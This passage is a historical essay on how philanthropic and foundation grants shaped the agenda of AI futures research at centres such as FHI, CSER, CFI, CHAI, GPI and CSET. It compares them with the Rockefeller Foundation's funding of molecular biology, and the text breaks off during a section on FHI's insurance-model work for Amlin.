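# How philanthropic grants to university centres shaped the agenda of AI futures research

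## The centres, their funders, and the ways a grant can shape research

AI futures research is the study of the long-term course, risks and governance of advanced artificial intelligence. From 2005 onward, much of it took place in a few university centres, chiefly at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and much of the money came from private donors and foundations. This arrangement raises an old question in the history of science about how far the funders of a new field also decide what it studies, which disciplines it hires from and how it describes its subject.

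Several terms recur in all the centres' work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people. AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including work on making them pursue intended goals. AI governance is the study of the rules, institutions and policies that steer how people build and use AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many of the centres' staff and funders supported one or both, though not all did.

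### Five centres

The oldest centre, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), opened in 2005 at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to its closing statement, its first term was three years and its staff included philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. FHI called its central subject macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes, but its researchers also wrote about human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial life. It closed on 16 April 2024.

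The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. AI is one of several subjects CSER studies. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* also lists environmental risks and obligations to future generations, and it credits CSER with particular skill in structured expert elicitation, a method of getting estimates from specialists when data are scarce while controlling for their biases.

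Price went on to lead a second Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in October 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* described ten projects, on topics ranging from aligning AI with human values to AI and democracy. As of December 2026, CFI and CSER are both still active and are hosted by Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

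Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. CHAI remains open and is hosted by the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. Its *Our People* page lists mostly computer scientists, with a few psychologists and a political scientist.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, ran from 2018 to the end of July 2025. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its first director. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, including questions about AI, population ethics, animal welfare and the timing of charitable gifts.

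### Who pays, and in what form

The centres have had three types of funder. The first is technology entrepreneurs, who give from their personal fortunes and often act on a conviction about where technology is heading. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* attributes FHI's founding mainly to a donation from one such entrepreneur, James Martin. Tallinn and Elon Musk are later examples. The second is general-purpose research foundations, such as the Leverhulme Trust, CFI's main funder. These pay for scholarship in many fields and have no particular position on AI. The third is donors linked to effective altruism, who compare causes before choosing among them and came to rank advanced AI highly. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest foundation in the field, and its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

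These types of funder overlap. Moskovitz, the biggest donor linked to effective altruism, is also a technology entrepreneur who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. A funder's type is therefore weak evidence of what the funder wanted.

The form of a grant matters at least as much. The recipient of an unrestricted grant may spend it on any part of its work. A programme grant, such as CFI's ten-year award, pays for a named theme over several years. In a project call, the funder names topics and researchers submit proposals, as in the 2015 grants programme that Musk financed through the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Funders have the most explicit say over topics in a project call. They have no formal say over how an unrestricted grant is spent, so any influence must come about in some other way.

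### Temporary money in a permanent university

A centre of this kind is seldom a separate legal body. The donor's agreement is with the university, and the centre's director works through a host faculty or department, which employs the centre's staff and runs its accounts. The host approves new posts, applies the university's rules on recruitment and pay, and issues the contracts. Most of these contracts end when the grant does, but professors with permanent posts, like Russell, keep their salaries whatever happens to the centre.

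Ten years of funding therefore counted as a long time. The announcement of CFI, which the Future of Life Institute carried in 2015, described the decade of funding as a step towards lasting careers in the area. It promised about ten postdoctoral posts and said the founders would seek additional, longer-term funding. They or their successors are still seeking it in 2026, and the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* invites gifts from philanthropists and companies.

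A host university can restrict a centre even when donors are willing to fund it. By FHI's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. An outside charity can help a centre get around some of these constraints. At CHAI, for example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative employs Russell's executive assistant, who works inside the centre.

A director on fixed-term funding must apply for more every few years, and so always has a reason to consider what funders want. But a topic may be missing from a centre's output because the host university would not approve a post, rather than because of the donor's preferences.

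### Four routes from a grant to an agenda

A grant has shaped an agenda if the research would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what Oxford would have researched without James Martin's money, so any claim of influence rests on a comparison, and the right comparison depends on how the influence worked. A grant can shape research in at least four ways, which can operate together: selection, conditions, anticipation and enlargement.

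In selection, a donor finds people who already hold a view and pays their salaries, which gives them time to write and a university affiliation. FHI is a plausible case. Bostrom published a paper on existential risks in 2002 and another on the cost of delayed technological development in 2003, before the institute existed, so FHI's donors cannot have introduced him to the subject. Measuring selection would ideally require the funder's shortlist and a record of what the rejected candidates went on to study. Comparing scholars' publications before and after an award also helps, since a scholar who simply continued the same line of work was not converted by the grant. Even then, the grant may not have changed what was researched, because a committed scholar might have done the same work on an ordinary academic salary. This is more likely for a tenured professor than for a young researcher on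 a short contract, whose alternative may have been a job in a different subject.

Conditions are the terms that a funder attaches to a grant, such as the topics in a call, the theme of a programme, or the outputs on which a renewal depends. They are the easiest of the four to study because they leave written records. Signs of a funder's influence include restrictive clauses, changes that a foundation's officer made to a proposal, and lines of work that begin with an award and stop when it ends. But the records can mislead, because applicants write the proposals and funders often copy their wording into the agreement. A condition may therefore record only what the researchers already wanted to do. Drafts are better evidence than the signed version. The host university may also have influenced the choice of topics, because a philosophy faculty that values articles in philosophy journals can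 push a centre towards philosophical topics without any request from a donor.

Researchers may also anticipate what a funder would like, without any clause in the grant or conversation with the funder, and adjust the application and then perhaps the research. This can happen even with an unrestricted grant, since it too comes up for renewal. Anticipation is much the hardest route to document, because people who trim their plans may not notice that they are doing it, and those who notice have little reason to say so in print. Insiders' histories are useful but partial, as Sandberg (2024) admits of *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his account of the institute where he worked for many years. Timing is better evidence. Anticipation is the likely cause if applicants move towards a foundation's new priority within a year or two of its announcement, including some who never win any money,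 while similar researchers who do not apply to that foundation stay where they were. The comparison with non-applicants is needed because progress in AI can lead a foundation to open an AI programme and a philosopher to start writing about AI at the same time, without either influencing the other.

Enlargement increases a topic's share of a field without changing anyone's existing research plans. If ten people work on topic A and ten on topic B, and a donor pays for thirty more to work on A, then A's share rises from a half to four-fifths, and newcomers will take A to be what the field is about. Much field-building, the deliberate effort to create a research field by funding people, centres, training and meetings, works in this way. GPI, for example, held twenty academic workshops and ran a programme that prepared young economists for doctoral study. Evidence of enlargement comes from comparing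 counts of posts, papers and students by topic with the same counts where the donor did not pay. The main rival explanation is again AI itself, since a topic that grew just as fast in universities without the money probably grew because the technology made it pressing.

Influence can also run from the scholars to the funders, which complicates all four. According to Cambridge's account of CSER, the centre's researchers advised philanthropic funders on emerging areas of risk research. If a centre and a foundation share a list of priorities, the foundation may have taken it from the centre, and only dated documents can show which had it first.

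### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

A much older case shows how hard these questions are to answer, even with good archives. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation, then one of the main patrons of American academic science, put Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist, in charge of its natural sciences division. He used the post to fund work that applied physical and chemical techniques to biology, in a programme that the Rockefeller Archive Center dates from 1933 to 1951. In 1938 he coined the name "molecular biology" for it.

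During the 1920s the foundation and its sister boards had given mostly for buildings and endowments, partly to avoid appearing to dictate to scientists. Weaver instead relied on medium-sized project grants, as Kohler shows in *The Management of Science* (1976). A typical grant was worth about $6,700 a year for three years. Because each one paid for a specific piece of work, Weaver could choose projects that fit his plan and often discreetly influence their content. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. In the same period the trustees abolished the grants that universities could spend as they liked.

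People inside the foundation worried about the effects described above. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led a review in 1934, wrote that if a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, many institutions would become enthusiastic about it, and that money carried the "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour". Simon Flexner, who chaired a panel of outside experts for the review, feared that scientists would take up subjects for the sake of the grants. He said he could point to projects whose design owed more to the foundation's scheme than to their feasibility. His account is testimony that scientists anticipated what the foundation wanted, though he was a declared opponent of planned research.

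There is a good case that the money did not redirect biology. Kohler found "nothing novel" in Weaver's central idea. Geneticists, embryologists and hormone researchers were already calling for more chemistry and physics in their subjects, and biologists knew both the ideal and how hard it was to work by. Weaver conceded in 1936 that a considerable part of his support had added to the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature. In the same report he maintained that some work would not have happened without the programme, citing Linus Pauling and Niels Bohr among his examples, but he was reporting on his own record.

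Kohler's evidence on the other side, drawn from who received the grants, is stronger than Weaver's word. Few of the people Weaver funded in biochemistry were biochemists by the usual academic definition. Most were chemists, physicists, physiologists or mathematicians. The older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent, and by the late 1930s a new generation had emerged that could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. On this reading, Weaver changed a discipline largely by choosing people from outside it. According to *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011), Kohler similarly concluded in later work that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping individuals who worked across disciplines.

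Other historians have made stronger claims on both sides. In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Lily Kay examines the foundation together with the California Institute of Technology, one of its chief beneficiaries, and concludes that their programme laid the groundwork for genetic engineering. Pnina Abir-Am had argued the opposite in 1982. According to García Deister's summary, she held that the foundation sped up the use of physical techniques in biology, but that its contribution to molecular biology as a discipline was more apparent than real. The historians Edward Yoxen, Robert Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst each published a reply. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* notes a related dispute over whether the foundation also abandoned promising lines of research, a loss that would not appear in a count of successes. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, expresses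 no such doubts in *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, which credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly".

The dispute is partly about what the grants are supposed to have produced. Abir-Am disputed the claim that grants made in the 1930s created the molecular biology of the 1960s, by which time governments had long been funding it on a larger scale. Rheinberger (2012), writing about the earlier period in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, counts Abir-Am herself among the historians who consider the foundation's role vital. He also gives weight to the scientists who fled Nazi Europe and to new instruments such as the electron microscope. These factors are hard to separate from the foundation's influence, because it helped many of the refugees resettle and paid for some of the instruments. The evidence for selection and enlargement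 in Weaver's programme is solid, but it is much less clear that his grants led established biologists to ask questions they would otherwise have left alone.

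## What funders said they were paying for

Historians could test Weaver's account of his programme against the Rockefeller Foundation's internal files. For AI futures research, the nearest equivalent is what the funders have published: calls for proposals, award notices and, in Open Philanthropy's case, explanations of why it made a grant. These documents are good evidence of amounts, durations and conditions, but weaker evidence of motive, because funders write them for the public and often let the recipient check them first, as Open Philanthropy did with its pages on CHAI, GPI and the Georgetown centre described below. The published reasons may not be the real ones, and even if they are, they do not establish what the scholars would have studied without the money.

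### A field with few organisations to fund

The earliest of these documents is Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a brief survey that staff wrote to help decide which causes to examine more closely. It lists seven organisations that worked on global catastrophic risk in general, and estimates the combined budgets of such groups at a few million dollars a year. The largest were FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, with about $1.1 million each. CSER had a board and one employee, and was applying for grants.

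The list was short partly because the staff counted only groups that dealt with catastrophe as a whole. They covered nuclear weapons, climate change, asteroids and pandemics in separate surveys. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, which they mentioned in passing, gave away roughly $10 million in 2011, mostly for work on climate change. That is more than the seven groups together seem to have spent in a year.

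The survey relied mainly on conversations with two people, Carl Shulman of FHI and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, both of whom worked for organisations on the list. Shulman warned the foundation that published estimates of existential risk are biased because people who think the risk is large are more likely to write about it. Such people are presumably also more likely to found institutes that study it.

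With so few candidates, a donor who wanted to support the subject could either fund the existing groups, whose founders had already defined it, or pay someone to start a new one. It could hardly choose between rival schools of thought. Open Philanthropy later did both. When it paid for a new centre, it was mostly choosing a director, along with that director's interests. The shortage of candidates also gave scholars some bargaining power, because a foundation that knows of only one suitable professor can't dictate that professor's research.

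CSER's earliest support is harder to trace in these documents. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists the main sources of money for the study of existential risk. It mentions both Tallinn and Musk, who sat on CSER's advisory board, but does not state how much either man gave the centre. A donor who is also a founder, as Tallinn was, can discuss the agenda with his colleagues directly and has little need of written conditions, so the absence of conditions is not evidence that he had no influence.

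### The 2015 project call

Tallinn also funded the conference that led to the best-documented grant competition in the field. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which he had helped to found, brought 79 people to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tallinn paid for the whole conference. It led to an open letter, a document on research priorities and a $10 million donation from Musk. The institute then based its call for proposals on the priorities document.

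Musk presented himself as following the scientists. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed with them. But the letter cannot have introduced him to the subject, since CSER's notice of the donation described him as one of its advisers (CSER, 2015).

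The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes plans for a first round of about $6 million, in project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and centre grants of up to $1.5 million. The institute would not fund research aimed at making AI more capable. It gave priority to work that would help keep AI beneficial even if its abilities grew far beyond those of 2015, though research on a near-term problem could qualify as a first step.

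The institute suggested topics in four areas:

- **Computer science:** proving that a system has certain formal properties, making sure that a system which meets its specification has no unwanted effects, protecting it from manipulation, and keeping it under human control once it is running.
- **Law and ethics:** liability, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the trade-offs a driverless car should make between injury to people and damage to property.
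- **Economics:** forecasts of the labour market, labour policy, and how a society with little employment could flourish.
- **Education:** summer schools for young AI researchers, and short courses for journalists, policymakers and philanthropists.

It called this list very incomplete and accepted proposals on other topics. Applicants who wanted to set up a centre had much less freedom. The centre had to study AI policy, including forecasting, and the institute gave it three questions to answer. The institute expected the question of which policies best met the chosen criteria to take up most of the work.

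The Future of Life Institute warned in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) that it would refuse proposals that merely recast an existing research programme to fit the theme. After making an award, it kept some control: a committee would review multi-year grants annually and could raise, cut or end them, partly depending on whether the work still fitted the spirit of the original proposal. But principal investigators needed no academic credentials, so people whom a university department might not have hired could apply.

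About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and 37 of them received grants. The institute gave the total awarded as $7.1 million, but the individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. Judging by their titles, 25 of the awards were for technical research. These came to about $4.0 million, or 60% of the listed money, compared with the roughly half that the institute had expected to go to computer science. Research on policy, law, ethics, economics and forecasting got a third, close to the expected 35%. Education and meetings got 7% instead of the expected 15%. A few titles are hard to classify. This tally counts Michael Wellman's project on AI threats to the financial system as technical, for example, but moving it would lower the technical share only to 57%. The institute had said in advance that it would adjust the proportions to the number and quality of applications,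 so the applicants and reviewers probably account for much of the difference.

Two-thirds of the non-technical research money went to a single award of $1.5 million for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence" under Bostrom. It was the only centre grant and was for the maximum amount. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes it as a £1 million grant to FHI and CSER for both policy and technical research. An open competition to establish a centre had therefore funded two existing ones, as one would expect in a field with so few organisations.

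Open Philanthropy also took part in the selection. Its staff read first-round applications with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, and the foundation added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy also sent representatives to the final selection meeting. Musk had stipulated that his money be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, which made it hard to spend the whole sum if any projects were shorter. Open Philanthropy suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed. Musk's condition therefore changed the timetable of some projects but not, as far as anyone reported, their subject.

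Another rule may have unintentionally affected which research was funded. On the advice of reviewers, the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants from leading institutions then withdrew strong proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets had contributed to the withdrawals, and that this might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is the method behind today's leading AI systems. Nobody had asked the applicants why they withdrew, so the explanation is a guess, though an informed one from a funder with no obvious reason to publicise the problem.

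### The Leverhulme Trust's open competition

The Leverhulme Trust named no topics. Its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) offered up to £10 million over ten years to each of a new set of research centres. The trust wanted "disruptive" thinking on a subject of significance to contemporary societies, expected applicants to draw on a range of disciplines, and allowed each British university one bid. Before the second round, Gordon Marshall, the trust's director, similarly told Smith (2017), in *Leverhulme boss be bold to capture research centre funding*, that the boldest ideas would win. The trust did exclude medical research from a later round, according to C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a notice for Cambridge researchers.

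The Leverhulme Trust allowed each university only one bid, so universities did part of the selection themselves. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, for instance, describes an internal contest to choose the university's entry for the next round. Cambridge must likewise have chosen AI in 2015, over anything else its scholars wanted to propose, before the trust considered the idea. The trust then chose AI from among the universities' bids, and both Oxford and Cambridge announced the award as the full £10 million.

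Even a competition with no set topic can influence how applicants frame a subject. According to Fundermental's *Picking winners* (2015), a blog post by someone who was advising applicants at the time, the trust required that no equivalent centre exist anywhere in the world. This was a difficulty for a bid on the long-term future of AI, since FHI and CSER already worked on it. The bid came out of CSER, whose executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, announced the result in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015). He wrote that CFI would have a broader remit than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence, and would consider nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. In the same announcement, Price credited Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities with making the proposal possible.

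The trust demanded novel research involving several disciplines, which gave the applicants a good reason to broaden the subject. They may have wanted to do so anyway. Philosophers and social scientists at Cambridge had their own interests in AI, and CFI was meant to build on the agenda of the Puerto Rico conference, which had also covered more than superintelligence.

For the partners outside Cambridge, the award looks more like an expansion of existing work. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom said the money would let FHI scale up its own research, and he did not mention any change of direction.

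### Founding grants at Berkeley and Georgetown

Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI followed its decision, early in 2016, to make the risks of advanced AI a major focus for the year. The foundation had talked with Stuart Russell several times about supporting his work, and after that decision it began to discuss a new centre with him in concrete terms. In August it recommended $5,555,550 over five years.

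Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) gives reasons for the grant that are mostly about building a field. The foundation thought a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and would help establish the subject within machine learning. It had been studying how philanthropists create new fields, and had the impression that those who succeeded had very often funded academic centres. Russell also seemed to its staff more focused on the risks that concerned them than any other mainstream academic of comparable seniority they knew of.

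The page lists topics that CHAI "may focus on", including the structure of human values and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave. This wording left Russell free to drop any of them. The foundation's internal forecast, which it also published, did not depend on progress on a particular problem either. It gave a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers.

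Smaller grants followed. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) describes one of $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Open Philanthropy gave another $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its work with CHAI, including a year's support for machine learning researchers the initiative had hired. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) dates the main renewal to January 2021. The renewal was worth $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, compared with $1.1 million a year under the founding grant. Open Philanthropy said the increase would let CHAI expand its research and student training on the potential risks of advanced AI.

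The grant that launched Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington was about ten times as large as CHAI's. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) gives the amount as $55 million over five years. The money was for advising policymakers on technology and national security, starting with AI. The foundation's staff believed that people in national security often focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents and arms races. They hoped better advice would correct this.

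Open Philanthropy's published account contains no condition on what CSET should conclude, but it shows how closely the foundation considered the views of the centre's director, Jason Matheny. Choosing a grantee this carefully left it with less need to set conditions. It described Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, as unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and broadly in sympathy with its own interest in doing as much good as possible. It feared that CSET might provoke premature regulation of AI, but was reassured because it thought the centre shared its caution. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Helen Toner, one of his founding staff, had worked at the foundation.

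The foundation gave CSET a further $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August, both for general support. CSET carried a report that put the August grant at $42 million and the total since 2019 at over $100 million. Cremer and Kemp calculated from the foundation's database that by December 2021 it had given $196 million for work on the potential risks of AI. On those figures, about half had gone to CSET, in Washington, so policy analysis had a much larger share of the foundation's spending on AI than it had in the 2015 call.

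The Hewlett Foundation, a general-purpose American funder, gave CSET narrower support, with a grant of $2 million over two years for a programme on AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics (*Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program*, 2019). The programme was to start with an introduction to how AI and cybersecurity intersect, then cover offensive operations, defensive operations and the risk of accidents.

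### General support for the Global Priorities Institute

Open Philanthropy's first grant to GPI, in February 2018, was for £2,410,953 over five years, including a supplement added in 2019. Open Philanthropy classed it as general support but listed what GPI planned to fund: three early-career research fellows in philosophy or economics, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. The second grant, $3,298,715 in 2020, was also classed as general support and meant for fellows in those two disciplines. Open Philanthropy said a committee set the amount this time by combining its members' judgments.

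GPI was already a philosophy and economics institute, so the wording probably came from its own plans. Still, the money reinforced those two disciplines and did nothing to bring in others, such as political scientists or engineers.

Four more rounds followed: £2,391,333 over four years in 2021, £2,005,206 over two years in 2022, £2,065,000 in February 2023, and two grants totalling £2,395,000, which Open Philanthropy dates to October 2023. Open Philanthropy described the last two grants as support for operational costs, paid through Oxford and Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity associated with effective altruism. The grants it lists for GPI total $17.6 million.

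The stated purpose of the grants changed over time. The 2018 grant came under the foundation's interest in effective altruism. By 2021, according to Good Ventures, the aim was to increase the number of people doing research on humanity's long-run future, and in 2022 Open Philanthropy placed the support within its work on global catastrophic risks. A researcher at GPI could have read these descriptions as a hint about which topics would please the funder. The changes could equally reflect a reorganisation of the foundation's departments, and the grant pages do not show which.

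### Which decisions each form of grant leaves to scholars

These awards fit the three forms of grant only roughly. GPI's money came closest to an unrestricted grant, although it had posts in named disciplines attached. CHAI's awards, like CFI's, were programme grants. The table shows who made the main decisions in one example of each form.

| Decision | Unrestricted grant (GPI, 2018) | Programme grant (CFI, 2015) | Project call (Future of Life Institute, 2015) |
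|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The institute, which already had one when the funder chose it | The applicants, who then had ten years on that theme | The funder set the theme and suggested topics; applicants chose within it |
| Disciplines | Philosophy or economics, in the stated plan for new posts | The applicants, but the trust expected several | The funder published rough shares for each field, then adjusted them |
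| Individual projects | The institute's researchers | The centre's researchers | Applicants proposed them; reviewers and a panel chose |
| Change of direction | Possible at any time, with renewal in mind | Possible within the theme | Subject to a yearly review against the original proposal |

The project call left scholars the fewest decisions, but it spread money over 37 recipients, few of whom depended on the institute for their whole careers. A computer scientist with a permanent post could take $200,000 for a study of anomaly detection, do the study and go back to other work. For a fellow at GPI, the grant might be paying the entire salary. The freedom to choose a project matters less to someone who will need the same foundation's approval in two years, so researchers on the most permissive grants could still be the ones who did the most to anticipate what the funder wanted.

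### What the funders thought would have happened anyway

Funders sometimes estimated what their money changed. In the rules for its grant competition, the Future of Life Institute said it wanted research that would "otherwise go unperformed", and told applicants that a suitable project would generally be a poor candidate for the main US government science agencies or for corporate funding. Open Philanthropy was less sure that the competition had achieved this. It thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most would. Because Open Philanthropy had an interest in believing that its grants mattered, its admission that some projects might have been funded anyway deserves more weight than its doubt that most would have been.

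The most detailed estimate concerns CHAI. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce such a centre without substantial new money, and knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. But Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, and Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. If the application had succeeded, a similar centre might have opened a year or so later, with public money and different reviewers.

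CHAI depended on Open Philanthropy more than Russell's choice of subject did. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, spread over ten years. The Future of Life Institute made its award a year before CHAI existed, for a project called "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", and value alignment was also the first topic on Open Philanthropy's list for the centre. Without Open Philanthropy, Russell would probably have pursued the same question with fewer students and colleagues.

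## The Future of Humanity Institute: its topics and its money compared over time

FHI lasted nineteen years, and both its funders and its subjects changed several times, so comparing when topics and grants appeared gives a rough test of who set the agenda. A topic should appear after the money for it if grants set the agenda, and before the money if the researchers did.

Sandberg's final report is the fullest record, but as an insider he has an obvious reason to remember the ideas as coming first and the donors as following. His dates are more trustworthy than his explanations because many of the dates match the funders' own pages or Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which was compiled largely from public documents.

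### Income from 2005 to 2024

FHI's first funding was a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin gave Oxford in 2005. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom sought the money himself, making his case to the university's development office after he heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, a fellow philosopher interested in human enhancement.

The Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created, gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The school's programme on the impacts of future technology, FutureTech, provided another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. The insurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and a few individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg estimates that 60% of the income from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors.

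The amounts add up to about £4.4 million, or some £400,000 a year, and they give shares of 57%, 21% and 22%. If the £225,000 is already part of the £760,000, the shares are 60%, 22% and 18%. Either way, Sandberg's percentages fit the income he itemises, but they seem to omit a good deal:

- the European Union's money for a project on human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008;
- the Leverhulme Trust's support for a project on population ethics, which began in about 2014;
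- $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 project call;
- a European Research Council award of €2 million, also from 2015.

The omissions may be innocent, since another Oxford centre shared the enhancement project and may have held the account, and FHI would have spent most of the 2015 awards after 2016. Even so, at the exchange rates of the time, adding the two 2015 awards alone would raise the total to about £7 million and cut the Martin School's share to 36%. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) put FHI's revenue at around £1 million a year and described most of it as academic grants, a category missing from Sandberg's split.

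Open Philanthropy then became by far the largest funder. It gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.4 million in 2018 (Sandberg and Oxford both put the figure at £13.3 million). Its grants database lists eight grants to FHI totalling $20.4 million, none of which arrived before 2016. That is more than twice the total from all the other funders for whom Sandberg gives figures.

| Period | Largest known sources of income | Main topics |
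|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | Martin School; European Union | Human enhancement, catastrophic risk, methods for thinking about uncertain futures |
| 2011–2014 | Martin School, through FutureTech; Amlin from 2013 | AI risk, automation of jobs, errors in insurance models |
| 2015–2017 | Future of Life Institute; European Research Council; Open Philanthropy | AI safety, decisions under uncertainty, biosecurity, AI governance from 2017 |
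| 2018–2024 | Open Philanthropy | AI governance, AI safety, biosecurity, training of young researchers, later digital minds |

### Human enhancement and the European Union

Human enhancement means using drugs, genetics or devices to raise people's abilities beyond what is normal for a healthy person. It was a major focus of FHI's first years and the subject of its first large project, ENHANCE, which the European Union funded. FHI and its neighbour, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, handled the project's work on cognitive enhancement, which covers memory, attention and other mental abilities.

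A well-known product of this period is the reversal test, which Bostrom and his colleague Toby Ord published in 2006. To apply it, someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence considers whether it would be good to lower it. If they reject both changes, they need some reason to think the present level is the best one. Without such a reason, their objection may be only a preference for the status quo.

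Bostrom was interested in human enhancement before the European Union funded FHI's work on it. In 1998 he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association to promote the improvement of human biology through technology. When FHI opened, according to Timelines Wiki, he named enhancement as one of its three streams of work, beside global catastrophic risks and better methods for studying large questions. The EU project probably increased enhancement's share of that work, since FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director and one sizeable grant could shift the whole institute's focus.

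Work on enhancement also declined after the grant ended. It was winding down by 2010, according to Sandberg because enhancement looked likely to matter less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes, and because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. He does not mention the end of the European money, though that is an obvious possible reason. The books on enhancement that FHI's researchers helped to edit in 2009 and 2011 could be the last results of work that the project had paid for. But the Martin School was still supporting FHI and asked it only to look for long-term, overarching issues, so the institute could have kept enhancement as its main subject.

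It is also unclear how much of the enhancement money paid for research on enhancement, since a grant's title is an unreliable guide to how researchers spend their time. Sandberg recalls that the staff produced the outputs the project required while keeping a "protected space" for the questions that really interested them. In the same three years, FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation (copying a brain's functional structure into software) and a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book on those risks.

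The staff nonetheless felt that such grants pulled them off course. Sandberg reproduces a comment from LessWrong, an online forum that grew partly out of an FHI blog. The commenter blamed the scattered look of FHI's research on a lack of unrestricted funds. Without enough private money, the commenter explained, the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" and so do some work that was less relevant to the problems it cared about. The commenter also worried that private donors might then hold this work against FHI.

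This was an appeal for donations, so it was meant to persuade as well as describe. But Sandberg repeats the complaint years later, when there was nothing left to raise money for. He adds that the university had a similar effect, because appointment panels included outside faculty members and new recruits had to produce work that other academics would recognise. He advises anyone starting a similar institute that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. The appeal and Sandberg's later account are direct testimony that grants changed what scholars at FHI studied, but they concern conventional academic funders, and the staff saw private philanthropy as the remedy.

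### Insurance models and the automation of jobs

Amlin came to FHI wanting to know whether insurers' shared computer models could produce a crisis like the one that struck the banks in 2007 and 2008. Much of the industry uses the same leading models to estimate losses from disasters such as hurricanes. If every firm used a different model, one firm's underestimate would tend to offset another's overestimate. When firms share a model, they can all underestimate the losses from the same hurricane, hold too little money to cover them and get into trouble together.

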